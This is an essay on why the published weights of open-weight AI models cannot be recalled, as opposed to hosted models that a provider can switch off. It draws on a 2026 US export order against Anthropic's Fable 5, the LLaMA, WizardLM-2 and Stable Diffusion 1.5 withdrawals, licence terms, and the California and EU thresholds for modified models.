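# Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled, and what a duty to stop a model can still mean

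## Open weights, hosted models and what it takes to stop one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Many of the leading Chinese language models are open-weight, while most of the leading American ones run on servers their providers control, and the public uses them over a network. Since 2024, legislators have written several laws and bills that would require developers to be able to shut down their models. It is easy to see how a company could do this with a model on its own servers, but much less clear what the duty could mean for a model whose weights people in many countries already have.

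### Weights, and what running a model means

In training, a computer adjusts a model's weights over a very large number of examples until the output comes close to what the developers want. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a likely next piece of text. It repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, requires no contact with the developer.

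The files are large but easy to copy. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion weights in a file of 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). That is two bytes per weight, and the file fits on a portable hard drive. Running such a model costs far more than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with a little over half as many weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, even with the weights rounded to one byte apiece. But small models run on a personal computer.

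Open weights differ from open-source software. Programmers who release open-source software publish its source code, the instructions people can read, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Weights are closer to a compiled program, which a computer executes and a person cannot usefully read. Someone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, but often has neither the training data nor the code needed to rebuild it from scratch. Solaiman and colleagues note that people in the field still disagree about what "open source" should mean for AI. "Open-weight" is the narrower term, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models whose weights the public can download.

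A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. People use it through a web page, and programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API), but the weights stay on the servers. A model can be both hosted and open-weight, so whether it can be stopped depends on whether the provider has the only copies. Z.ai gave its paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights three days later. By the next day, Willison could choose among nine hosting providers, companies that run a model on their own servers for customers, through a marketplace called OpenRouter.

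### What the provider of a hosted model can do

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can intervene at several points. It can require users to identify themselves, limit how much they use the model, and block an account at any time. It can keep records and search them for misuse. It can add filters, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. The provider can add or tighten these filters long after release without changing the weights. It can also replace one version of the model with another, or switch the model off.

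In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, to an earlier version. Outside evaluators found the updated version excessively sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged self-harm. Users had nothing to uninstall, and nobody outside OpenAI had the faulty weights, so nobody could keep using them against its wishes. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site that stores model files for download). If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but the old copies would have worked exactly as before.

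These controls also have weaknesses. Attackers steal API keys, and users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A provider can sort its users only by what it knows about them, and this limit mattered a good deal in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two hosted models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

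Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to export or transfer either model, or to release it to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

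The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the suspension. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, though the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The government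 did not publish a full account of its reasons in the first week. On 18 June, when a bipartisan group of House members wrote to ask for them, Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that there was still no official explanation.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and it had not used either in this way before. The harder question was whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if the technology itself is not transferred. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that users of Fable 5 never see the weights, the architecture or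 the source code. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic and the government settled the matter before any court ruled on it. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the switch-off, with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Anthropic still had to restore the models on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions.

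The government's letter to one company cut off access within hours, and the company could restore it just as quickly. The cutoff went further than Commerce had ordered, since Americans lost access too. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

### A model that the letter could not have stopped

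Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the letter, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the same Commerce Department, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On a test of building working exploits from known browser flaws, it scored 21.4 percent, against 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards, and CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards in any case.

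If Commerce had wanted to treat GLM-5.2 as it treated Fable 5, a licence requirement would have had little effect on Z.ai, a Chinese company. The larger problem is that Z.ai could not have stopped the model even if it had cooperated. A letter like the one sent in June works because nobody can use the model unless the company that receives the letter keeps answering requests. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so if it had closed its own service the next morning, the copies at CAISI and at the other hosting providers would have gone on working. American officials could also have written to American hosting providers, but each could have switched off only its own copy.

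Some users count this as an advantage. Solaiman and colleagues list stable access as one benefit of running a model on one's own machines, because no outside party can change the version or take it away. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions reports that the June switch-off renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology.

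### Stopping, withdrawal, recall and stop mandates

Debates about shutting models down often conflate stopping, withdrawing and recalling a model. Stopping a model means ending its operation, as Anthropic did for its customers on 12 June. Withdrawing a model means ending its further supply. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, it would be withdrawing the model, but everyone who already had the file could still run it and pass it on. Recalling a model means getting back or disabling copies that others already hold. Recalling GLM-5.2 would require removing or disabling many copies, including CAISI's.

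When a model exists only as a hosted service, withdrawing it also stops it, and there are no copies to recall. When Anthropic wrote in June of "recalling" a commercial model, no customer had a copy to give back. The publisher of an open-weight model can stop offering it, but cannot on its own recall or stop the copies other people already have.

A stop mandate is a legal duty to be able to halt a model, or to halt it when ordered. The June letter amounted to the second kind. Commerce formally demanded only a licence, but Anthropic had none and could not tell its foreign users from the rest, so it had to halt the models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to have the ability to halt a model in place beforehand.

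### Four conditions for a stop

To stop a model, someone has to know where every copy is, have a technical means of reaching it, have authority over whoever holds it, and be able to check that it has stopped. Any copy for which one of these conditions is not met can keep running.

Fable 5 ran only on Anthropic's own services and on a few cloud platforms that had contracts with Anthropic, so Anthropic knew where it was running. Nobody knows everywhere that GLM-5.2 is running. Hugging Face can count downloads, but the count does not show which machines the file was copied to afterwards. The public knows about CAISI's copy only because CAISI described how it ran its tests.

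A provider can stop a hosted model because it controls the servers, but a developer has no such control over weights stored on someone else's computer. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for the user to disable.

Even in June, a customer argued in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic also objected to the order but complied the same evening, which was what mattered for stopping the model. Holders of an open-weight model live under many governments. The US government can give orders to a hosting provider in California, and the Chinese government can give them to Z.ai, but neither can do much about a copy in the other's territory or one whose owner it cannot identify.

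Checking that a model has stopped is the condition people most easily forget. Any customer could see on the night of 12 June that Fable 5 no longer answered, but outsiders could not see whether Anthropic's foreign employees had also stopped using it inside the company, as the letter required. Checking is far harder with published weights, because a copy on a private machine gives no outward sign that it is running. It is a little easier for large models. A report on open weights by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where there is a company to receive a legal demand. A government that worked through those companies might well find the copies of GLM-5.2 with the most users, but it would find hardly any copies of a model small enough to run on a laptop.

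## Why published weights cannot be called back

The publisher of an open-weight model can delete its download page, but this doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can recall all existing copies of a model's weights once the public can download them.

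A developer can lose the ability to shut down a model within days of launching it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its largest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own platform. For eleven days Moonshot could have switched K3 off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. From then on, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without dealing with Moonshot.

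### The path of a weight file

Moonshot controls its own page on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face controls the servers behind it. All four conditions for a stop hold for the files on that page: both companies know where the files are, can delete them and have the right to do so, and anyone can load the page afterwards to check that they are gone. The first condition fails once someone completes a download, because the companies no longer know where every copy is. Hugging Face's download counts do not show where the copies are or how many exist. A server that fetches the model each time it starts adds to the total every time, while a copy that one colleague hands to another on a disk adds nothing.

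The downloaded file usually goes into a cache, a folder where software keeps files for reuse. The second condition fails here as well, because a model hub sends files when a user's computer asks for them but cannot delete them from that computer. Even if Hugging Face kept a perfect record of who had downloaded K3, it could only write to those people.

Some holders then upload the file again under their own accounts, on the same hub or another one. Such a mirror is as good as the original. Publishers and hubs often post a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which anyone can use to confirm that two copies are identical. The third condition fails for the publisher because it has no power over someone else's page. It has to ask the hub to act, and it needs a legal ground for asking. The hub has authority over every page on its own site, but it may have to find a great many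 of them. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, has deleted at least 50,000 models, according to research described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The same article reports that users had moved models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face, and that some had shared a program that uploads Civitai models there in batches.

File-sharing networks have no equivalent of the hub. In BitTorrent, a file travels in small pieces, and each computer that downloads a piece can pass it on. The person who first shared the file can leave once others hold a full set of pieces. Anyone who joins can see the network addresses of the computers currently sharing the file, so the first condition partly holds, although people who finished downloading and left no longer appear. But those computers may be in dozens of countries, and the network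 has no operator to whom a government or publisher could send an order. Some developers choose this route themselves. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which NTIA notes is designed specifically to prevent any one party from having control.

Companies that run the model on their own servers are the easiest holders to find, because they advertise. OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot published its weights (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A government's orders don't apply outside its borders, so the third condition fails abroad. The fourth is doubtful even at home, because a company can close its public service and keep using the model internally.

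Finally, some copies are on hardware with no network connection, such as a server in a locked room or a backup drive in a drawer. No one can detect or delete these copies remotely. An authority would have to learn of each one from a person and then go and get it.

According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer loses its usual controls over each copy that is downloaded but keeps them over the copies on its own servers. After 27 July, Moonshot could still have blocked a customer on its own platform, but the customer could have gone to one of the other providers the same afternoon.

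### LLaMA, 2023

Meta meant to share its first LLaMA language models, which had 7 billion to 65 billion weights, only with approved researchers. On 24 February 2023 it offered them to people at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put the files on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face. The news site Futurism thought the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access, and noted that Meta did not deny the leak.

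Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had posted a message from GitHub's staff about one of them. Another, dated 20 March 2023, survives in full. In it, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository, or project folder, called llama-dl, alleging that it hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had copied the repository. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of these copies, or forks, and alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

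Meta's letter to GitHub dealt with 403 copies at once, because GitHub knew where they all were and could remove them. But by then the BitTorrent link had been circulating for more than two weeks, and Meta had no comparable company to write to about the torrent. Bengio and colleagues say they know of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but LLaMA leaked despite Meta's restrictions on access, which shows that weights can escape without a break-in if one authorised recipient passes them on. Once that happens, the developer is in much the same position as one that published on purpose.

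### WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft withdrew its model faster, deleting WizardLM-2 a few hours after a group of its researchers in Beijing released it on 15 April 2024. WizardLM-2 was a set of language models whose largest member they had built by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The researchers said they had accidentally missed the required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft's rules also required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before publication.

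Several people had downloaded the model in those few hours, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. Microsoft pulled the model because the company had skipped a safety test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had found the model dangerous.

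At least one company was already running the model when Microsoft withdrew it. The hosting provider OctoAI had put the largest version on its servers almost as soon as it appeared. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes the episode and the tests the company ran after the withdrawal. OctoAI offered the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to replace it with better variants of Mixtral as they came out. OctoAI was open about what the model was, but an official who searched a list of hosted models for "WizardLM" would have missed it. Another provider could use a neutral name to hide a withdrawn model on purpose.

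### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written descriptions, with funding from Stability AI. IEEE Spectrum describes it as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images. After an earlier takedown request, Hugging Face had marked the model's page as having potentially disputed intellectual property rights, asked Runway and Stability AI to explain their positions, and reserved the right to disable the page.

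Runway's page for Stable Diffusion v1.5 disappeared in August 2024. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, a user named muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others to use a different source. People who followed the old link got a "404" (page not found) error. When one of them asked for access to the model on Hugging Face's forum, in aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the reply linked to another Hugging Face repository with the same content. That repository belonged to a one-member account named after the model. The account's Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*, lists 2.36 million downloads for the replacement and another 476,000 for a companion model that edits parts of an image.

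Other copies appeared elsewhere on the site. One user posted a page labeled as a mirror of Runway's repository. Another, hyliu, uploaded a single 15.2-gigabyte archive to *sd1.5backup*. A fast home connection can download a file that size in a few minutes.

The deletion did cause some trouble for users of Diffusers, a popular software library for image generators. Dhruv Nair, who works on the library, explained that it sometimes consulted Runway's repository to find out how to assemble the model from a single file of weights. This automatic step still worked for people who had the repository in their cache, but it failed for everyone else. Nair's remedy was to give the library the address of another copy.

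The withdrawal broke software that depended on one address but left the model itself intact. Runway had ended its own supply, which was all it could do. Hugging Face could also have deleted the replacement, which was on its servers, but not the copies in people's caches.

### What a licence can do

A licence is the publisher's permission to use a model, and under the most common open licences the publisher mostly cannot withdraw it. The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2, allows anyone who obtains a copy to use it, change it, sell it and pass it on, as long as they keep the licence notice with it. The licence has no expiry date and no termination clause. It does not contain the word "irrevocable", so a publisher could try to argue in court that it can withdraw permission. The Apache License 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b, rules out that argument because its copyright permission is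 expressly perpetual and irrevocable. Its separate permission to use the publisher's patents ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent.

Both licences also let recipients redistribute what they received. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.2, people who mirror it would still have Z.ai's express permission, so the company could hardly accuse them of infringement as Meta did with LLaMA.

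Moonshot AI published *Kimi-K3* under its own licence, which gives a broad permission much like MIT's and has no termination clause, but adds commercial conditions. A business that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since nearly all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot could therefore refuse an agreement to a large hosting provider, which gives it leverage over commercial supply that Z.ai lacks. But the condition does not apply to companies that use K3 only internally, or to hosting businesses under the limit.

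Other developers keep the right to end the licence itself. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may terminate its licence if a user breaches the terms, and a user who sues it for intellectual property infringement loses the licence automatically. Meta may also terminate the licence for Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023, if a user breaches the terms. The user must then delete the files and stop using them.

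That duty to delete applies only to users who have broken the terms. If Meta learned that Llama 2 was dangerous, it could not use the clause against a user who had kept to every condition. When a user does break the terms, the developer has to find out, identify the person and, if they refuse to comply, persuade a court to act. It is also unsettled how far copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates and no person writes. Terminating the licence changes only the holder's legal position. The file stays on the disk, and the software that runs it does not check for a valid licence. A company with lawyers and customers will probably delete the file anyway, but someone who is already using the model for a crime has little reason to. NTIA concedes that licences which restrict how people use a model can be hard to enforce.

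### How far the claim goes

Withdrawing a model can still limit its spread. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, although a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. When NTIA asked for comments on open weights in 2024, GitHub argued that most of what people put on the internet stays obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only because platforms help people find it. GitHub had an interest in the debate, but its argument seems right, since a torrent that nobody links to attracts few downloads. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was easy to replace partly because Hugging Face went on hosting the replacement under an obvious name.

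Models also lose users to newer ones. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and each new release gave users who wanted the best results good reason to switch. But the old models remain just as capable as they were. People still downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large numbers about two years after its release, when better image generators were available and its original page was gone. It was small and familiar, and a lot of software worked with it.

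The more serious limit is hardware. According to its model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights stored in 4 bits each. At half a byte per weight, that is 1,400 gigabytes. A large model normally runs on accelerators, which are processors with their own fast memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 H100s.

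The actual download is somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Holding it in memory takes at least 20 H100s. At roughly 25,000 dollars each, the price Solaiman and colleagues gave, the processors would cost about half a million dollars, not counting the servers around them or the extra memory the model needs while running.

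The same calculation gives very different results for other models. The figures below assume 4 bits per weight. Some of these models are released with more bits per weight, and reducing them to 4 can lower accuracy.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits each | 80 GB accelerators needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
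| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 33 GB | 1 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded three million times a month, fits on a single accelerator. Moonshot's K3 needs far more hardware. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 comes close to the hosted models of the leading American companies in some areas. It scored 88.3 on a set of command-line tasks, against 88.0 for Fable 5, though Fable 5 was well ahead on a broad exam of expert knowledge. If those results are roughly right, the open-weight models closest to the frontier are also the ones that the fewest people can run.

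The sum overstates the cost for someone who can accept slow answers, though. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it is divided into 896 parts, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, or word fragment, it produces. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 percent, are active at any one step. A computer has to store all the weights, because different tokens use different experts, but it calculates with only a small share of them at a time, which makes it practical to keep the model in slower and cheaper memory. In January 2026 the developer Alex Cheema reported that he was running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and 32 billion active at a time, on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Alpha Insights' *Kimi K2.5* gives his speed as 24 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. This is one enthusiast's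 report, and K3 would need more machines.

Specialised hardware is improving too. Dell's Hugging Face page for K3 lists only one compatible server, the XE9780 with Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators. Each B300 has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the whole download, and the server takes eight. The server is expensive, but a firm can buy one and keep it in its own building.

A one-gigabit connection can download K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours, and someone who cannot afford to run the model this year can store it until they can.

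## When a modified copy is still the same model

The LLaMA files on BitTorrent and the replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same content as the developers' releases. But many people change a model before they use it or pass it on. An order to stop "GLM-5.2" might or might not cover a version that a hospital has trained further on its own records, or one that a hobbyist has shrunk to fit a laptop. A model made by changing another model's weights is called a derivative, and anyone trying to find every copy of a model would first have to decide which derivatives count as copies.

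### Ways to make one model from another

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering legal questions in Portuguese. Many of the weights change, usually slightly, and the result is a complete model the same size as the original.

A less resource-intensive method leaves the original weights unchanged and stores only the changes to apply to them. A model's weights sit in large tables. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a full list of changes would have 16 million numbers. The best-known technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, learns two narrow tables instead, for example 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000. Multiplying them gives a full-size table of changes, but together they hold only 128,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. People publish this small add-on file, called an adapter, which does nothing until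 the user's software applies it to the weights of the model it was made for.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design. The simplest way is to average them, so a weight that is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40 in the merged model. This needs no training.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software chooses 16 levels for each small block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the levels are 0.1 apart, 0.137 becomes 0.1 and -0.42 becomes -0.4. Almost every number in the file changes, but the model usually answers much as it did before.

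In distillation, by contrast, a developer puts many questions to an existing model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different design. It contains none of the teacher's weights, so it is not a derivative, although it may have learned much of what the teacher could do. The developer may not need access to the teacher's weights, since a hosted model also gives answers.

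### What an order to stop "the model" should cover

An official could identify a model by its file's checksum, but that would match only exact copies, so anyone could escape the order by compressing theirs. An official could instead order a stop to every model with the dangerous ability. That fits the reason for the order, but it also covers models with no connection to the original. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the June letter, so an order defined by that ability would have covered all of them.

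The third option is descent, or whether the copy derives from the original's weights. Holders usually know what they downloaded, and nobody has to run a test before the order takes effect. But descent also covers harmless versions. The National Law Review gives two government-backed examples. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) builds on Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore's SEA-LION has also moved to a Qwen base. An order against Qwen that followed descent would reach both.

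The most workable rule is probably that an order to stop a model first covers every copy derived from it, then exempts any derivative whose holder can show that the dangerous ability is gone. Holders would have to pay for the testing, which some could not afford, but they could usually switch to another base model. An official who had to test every derivative before acting would never finish.

A compressed copy is the easiest case because it behaves like the original, so the order should cover it. It may even be riskier than the original, since Casper and colleagues list quantization, a form of compression, among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

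How a stop order should treat an adapter published without its base model depends on where the danger comes from. If the base model is dangerous, the adapter is useless wherever the base is no longer available, so there is little reason to pursue it separately. If the base is acceptable and the adapter makes it dangerous, the order has to name the adapter, because the base will stay available. A hosting provider that loads the two together is then running the forbidden model, even though no single file on its servers contains it.

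Suppose an order names developer A's model, and someone has averaged its weights with those of a model from developer B. The order covers the merged model because it descends from A's, even if A's weights made up only a twentieth of the mixture. A merge with so small a share of A's weights may well have lost the dangerous ability, and its holder should be able to show that. The order does not affect B's own model. It would make little sense to order B to stop the merged model, since B has no more power over it than A has.

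An order to stop a teacher model should not automatically cover a student distilled from it. The student may or may not have learned the dangerous ability, and it may have had several teachers. A regulator who has found the teacher dangerous has good reason to test the student, but should need a separate finding to stop it. A developer who has lost a model could therefore try to keep its ability by distilling it into a new one, but training a new model is much more work than rounding the weights of the old one.

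### California's ten-million-dollar line

Legislators have mostly approached these questions by asking when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) at a cost above $100 million. Under its final text, someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new one only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million.

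Under SB 1047, anyone who spent less than the fine-tuning threshold had no duties as a developer. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could have changed the dollar figure, and that a person had to cross the threshold alone. If one company spent $6 million on fine-tuning and a second spent another $6 million on the result, neither would have been a developer. Calvin, who worked for an advocacy group that supported the bill, expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting the work on purpose.

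Popular summaries of the bill mentioned only the cost threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, for example, the blogger thezvi wrote that the fine-tuner was responsible for fine-tunes costing $10 million or more and the original developer for cheaper ones. But the bill also set a computing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would cost about $30 million, so a company could have spent $20 million on fine-tuning without becoming a developer under the bill.

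In the draft of the bill that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described in July, a "derivative" included any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The final text also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy someone fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A merged copy was a derivative, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data, and merging uses none. An adapter on its own also seems not to have been a derivative, since every listed kind of derivative was a "copy" of the model.

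This was probably a drafting slip. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still describes a derivative as a copy or modified version, and legislators had no obvious reason to leave out the most common kind. Even on the broader reading, nobody would have had to stop a cheap fine-tune on a stranger's computer. The original developer would have had to consider possible modifications in its tests before release, and could have been liable for harm its model had materially enabled. But its shutdown duty would have covered only copies it controlled, and the stranger would have had no duties.

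### The European one-third line

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act allows that a modified model can be a new model, but does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original model's training. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

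The guidelines approximate training compute for many language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so to reach the threshold a modifier has to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. One of the Commission's own examples has 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion training tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A modifier would need to train on 6 trillion tokens to become its provider. Someone who fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens, a sizeable amount of specialised text, would have used one six-hundred-thousandth of that.

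Modifiers who neither know nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who exceeds the threshold on a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk.

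For a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the European line would be 3.3 × 10²⁵, almost the same as California's line. It falls in proportion for smaller models. But the European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

The Commission reasons in part that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. That suggests it expects the provider to anticipate the effects of smaller ones. But the amount of computing used in a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes the risk. Casper and colleagues note that harmful fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which puts it far below both thresholds. A company that builds the modified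 model into a product may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. Someone who only uploads the altered weights may have none, and the original provider cannot remove those weights.

High thresholds are sensible because, if every fine-tune made its author a provider, thousands of students and small firms would have to write technical documentation for models they had barely changed. That is a good reason to exempt them from documentation, but not from an order to stop. A law could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and still require anyone who holds a derivative to switch it off when told to.

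The rules also depend on who makes the change. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original provider never produces a new model, however much compute it uses. If Z.ai retrained GLM-5.2 with half the original compute, the result would still be the same model under the guidelines, but an outside firm that did the same would be the provider of a new one.

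For merges, the European Commission adds up the computing behind all the combined weights to decide whether the result passes 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would fall below the threshold, but a merge of the two would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and pass it. It is less clear whether the person who merged them would be the merged model's provider, because averaging the weights takes almost no computing and the one-third test doesn't specify whether the second model's training counts as part of the modification of the first.

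When a developer distills a model, by contrast, it need not count the computing that trained the teacher, although it must generally count the computing it used to generate answers that are not public. A student can therefore stay well under 10²⁵ operations even if its teacher was far above that. The Commission can still designate the student as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities, which amounts to the separate finding suggested above.

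### How many derivatives there are

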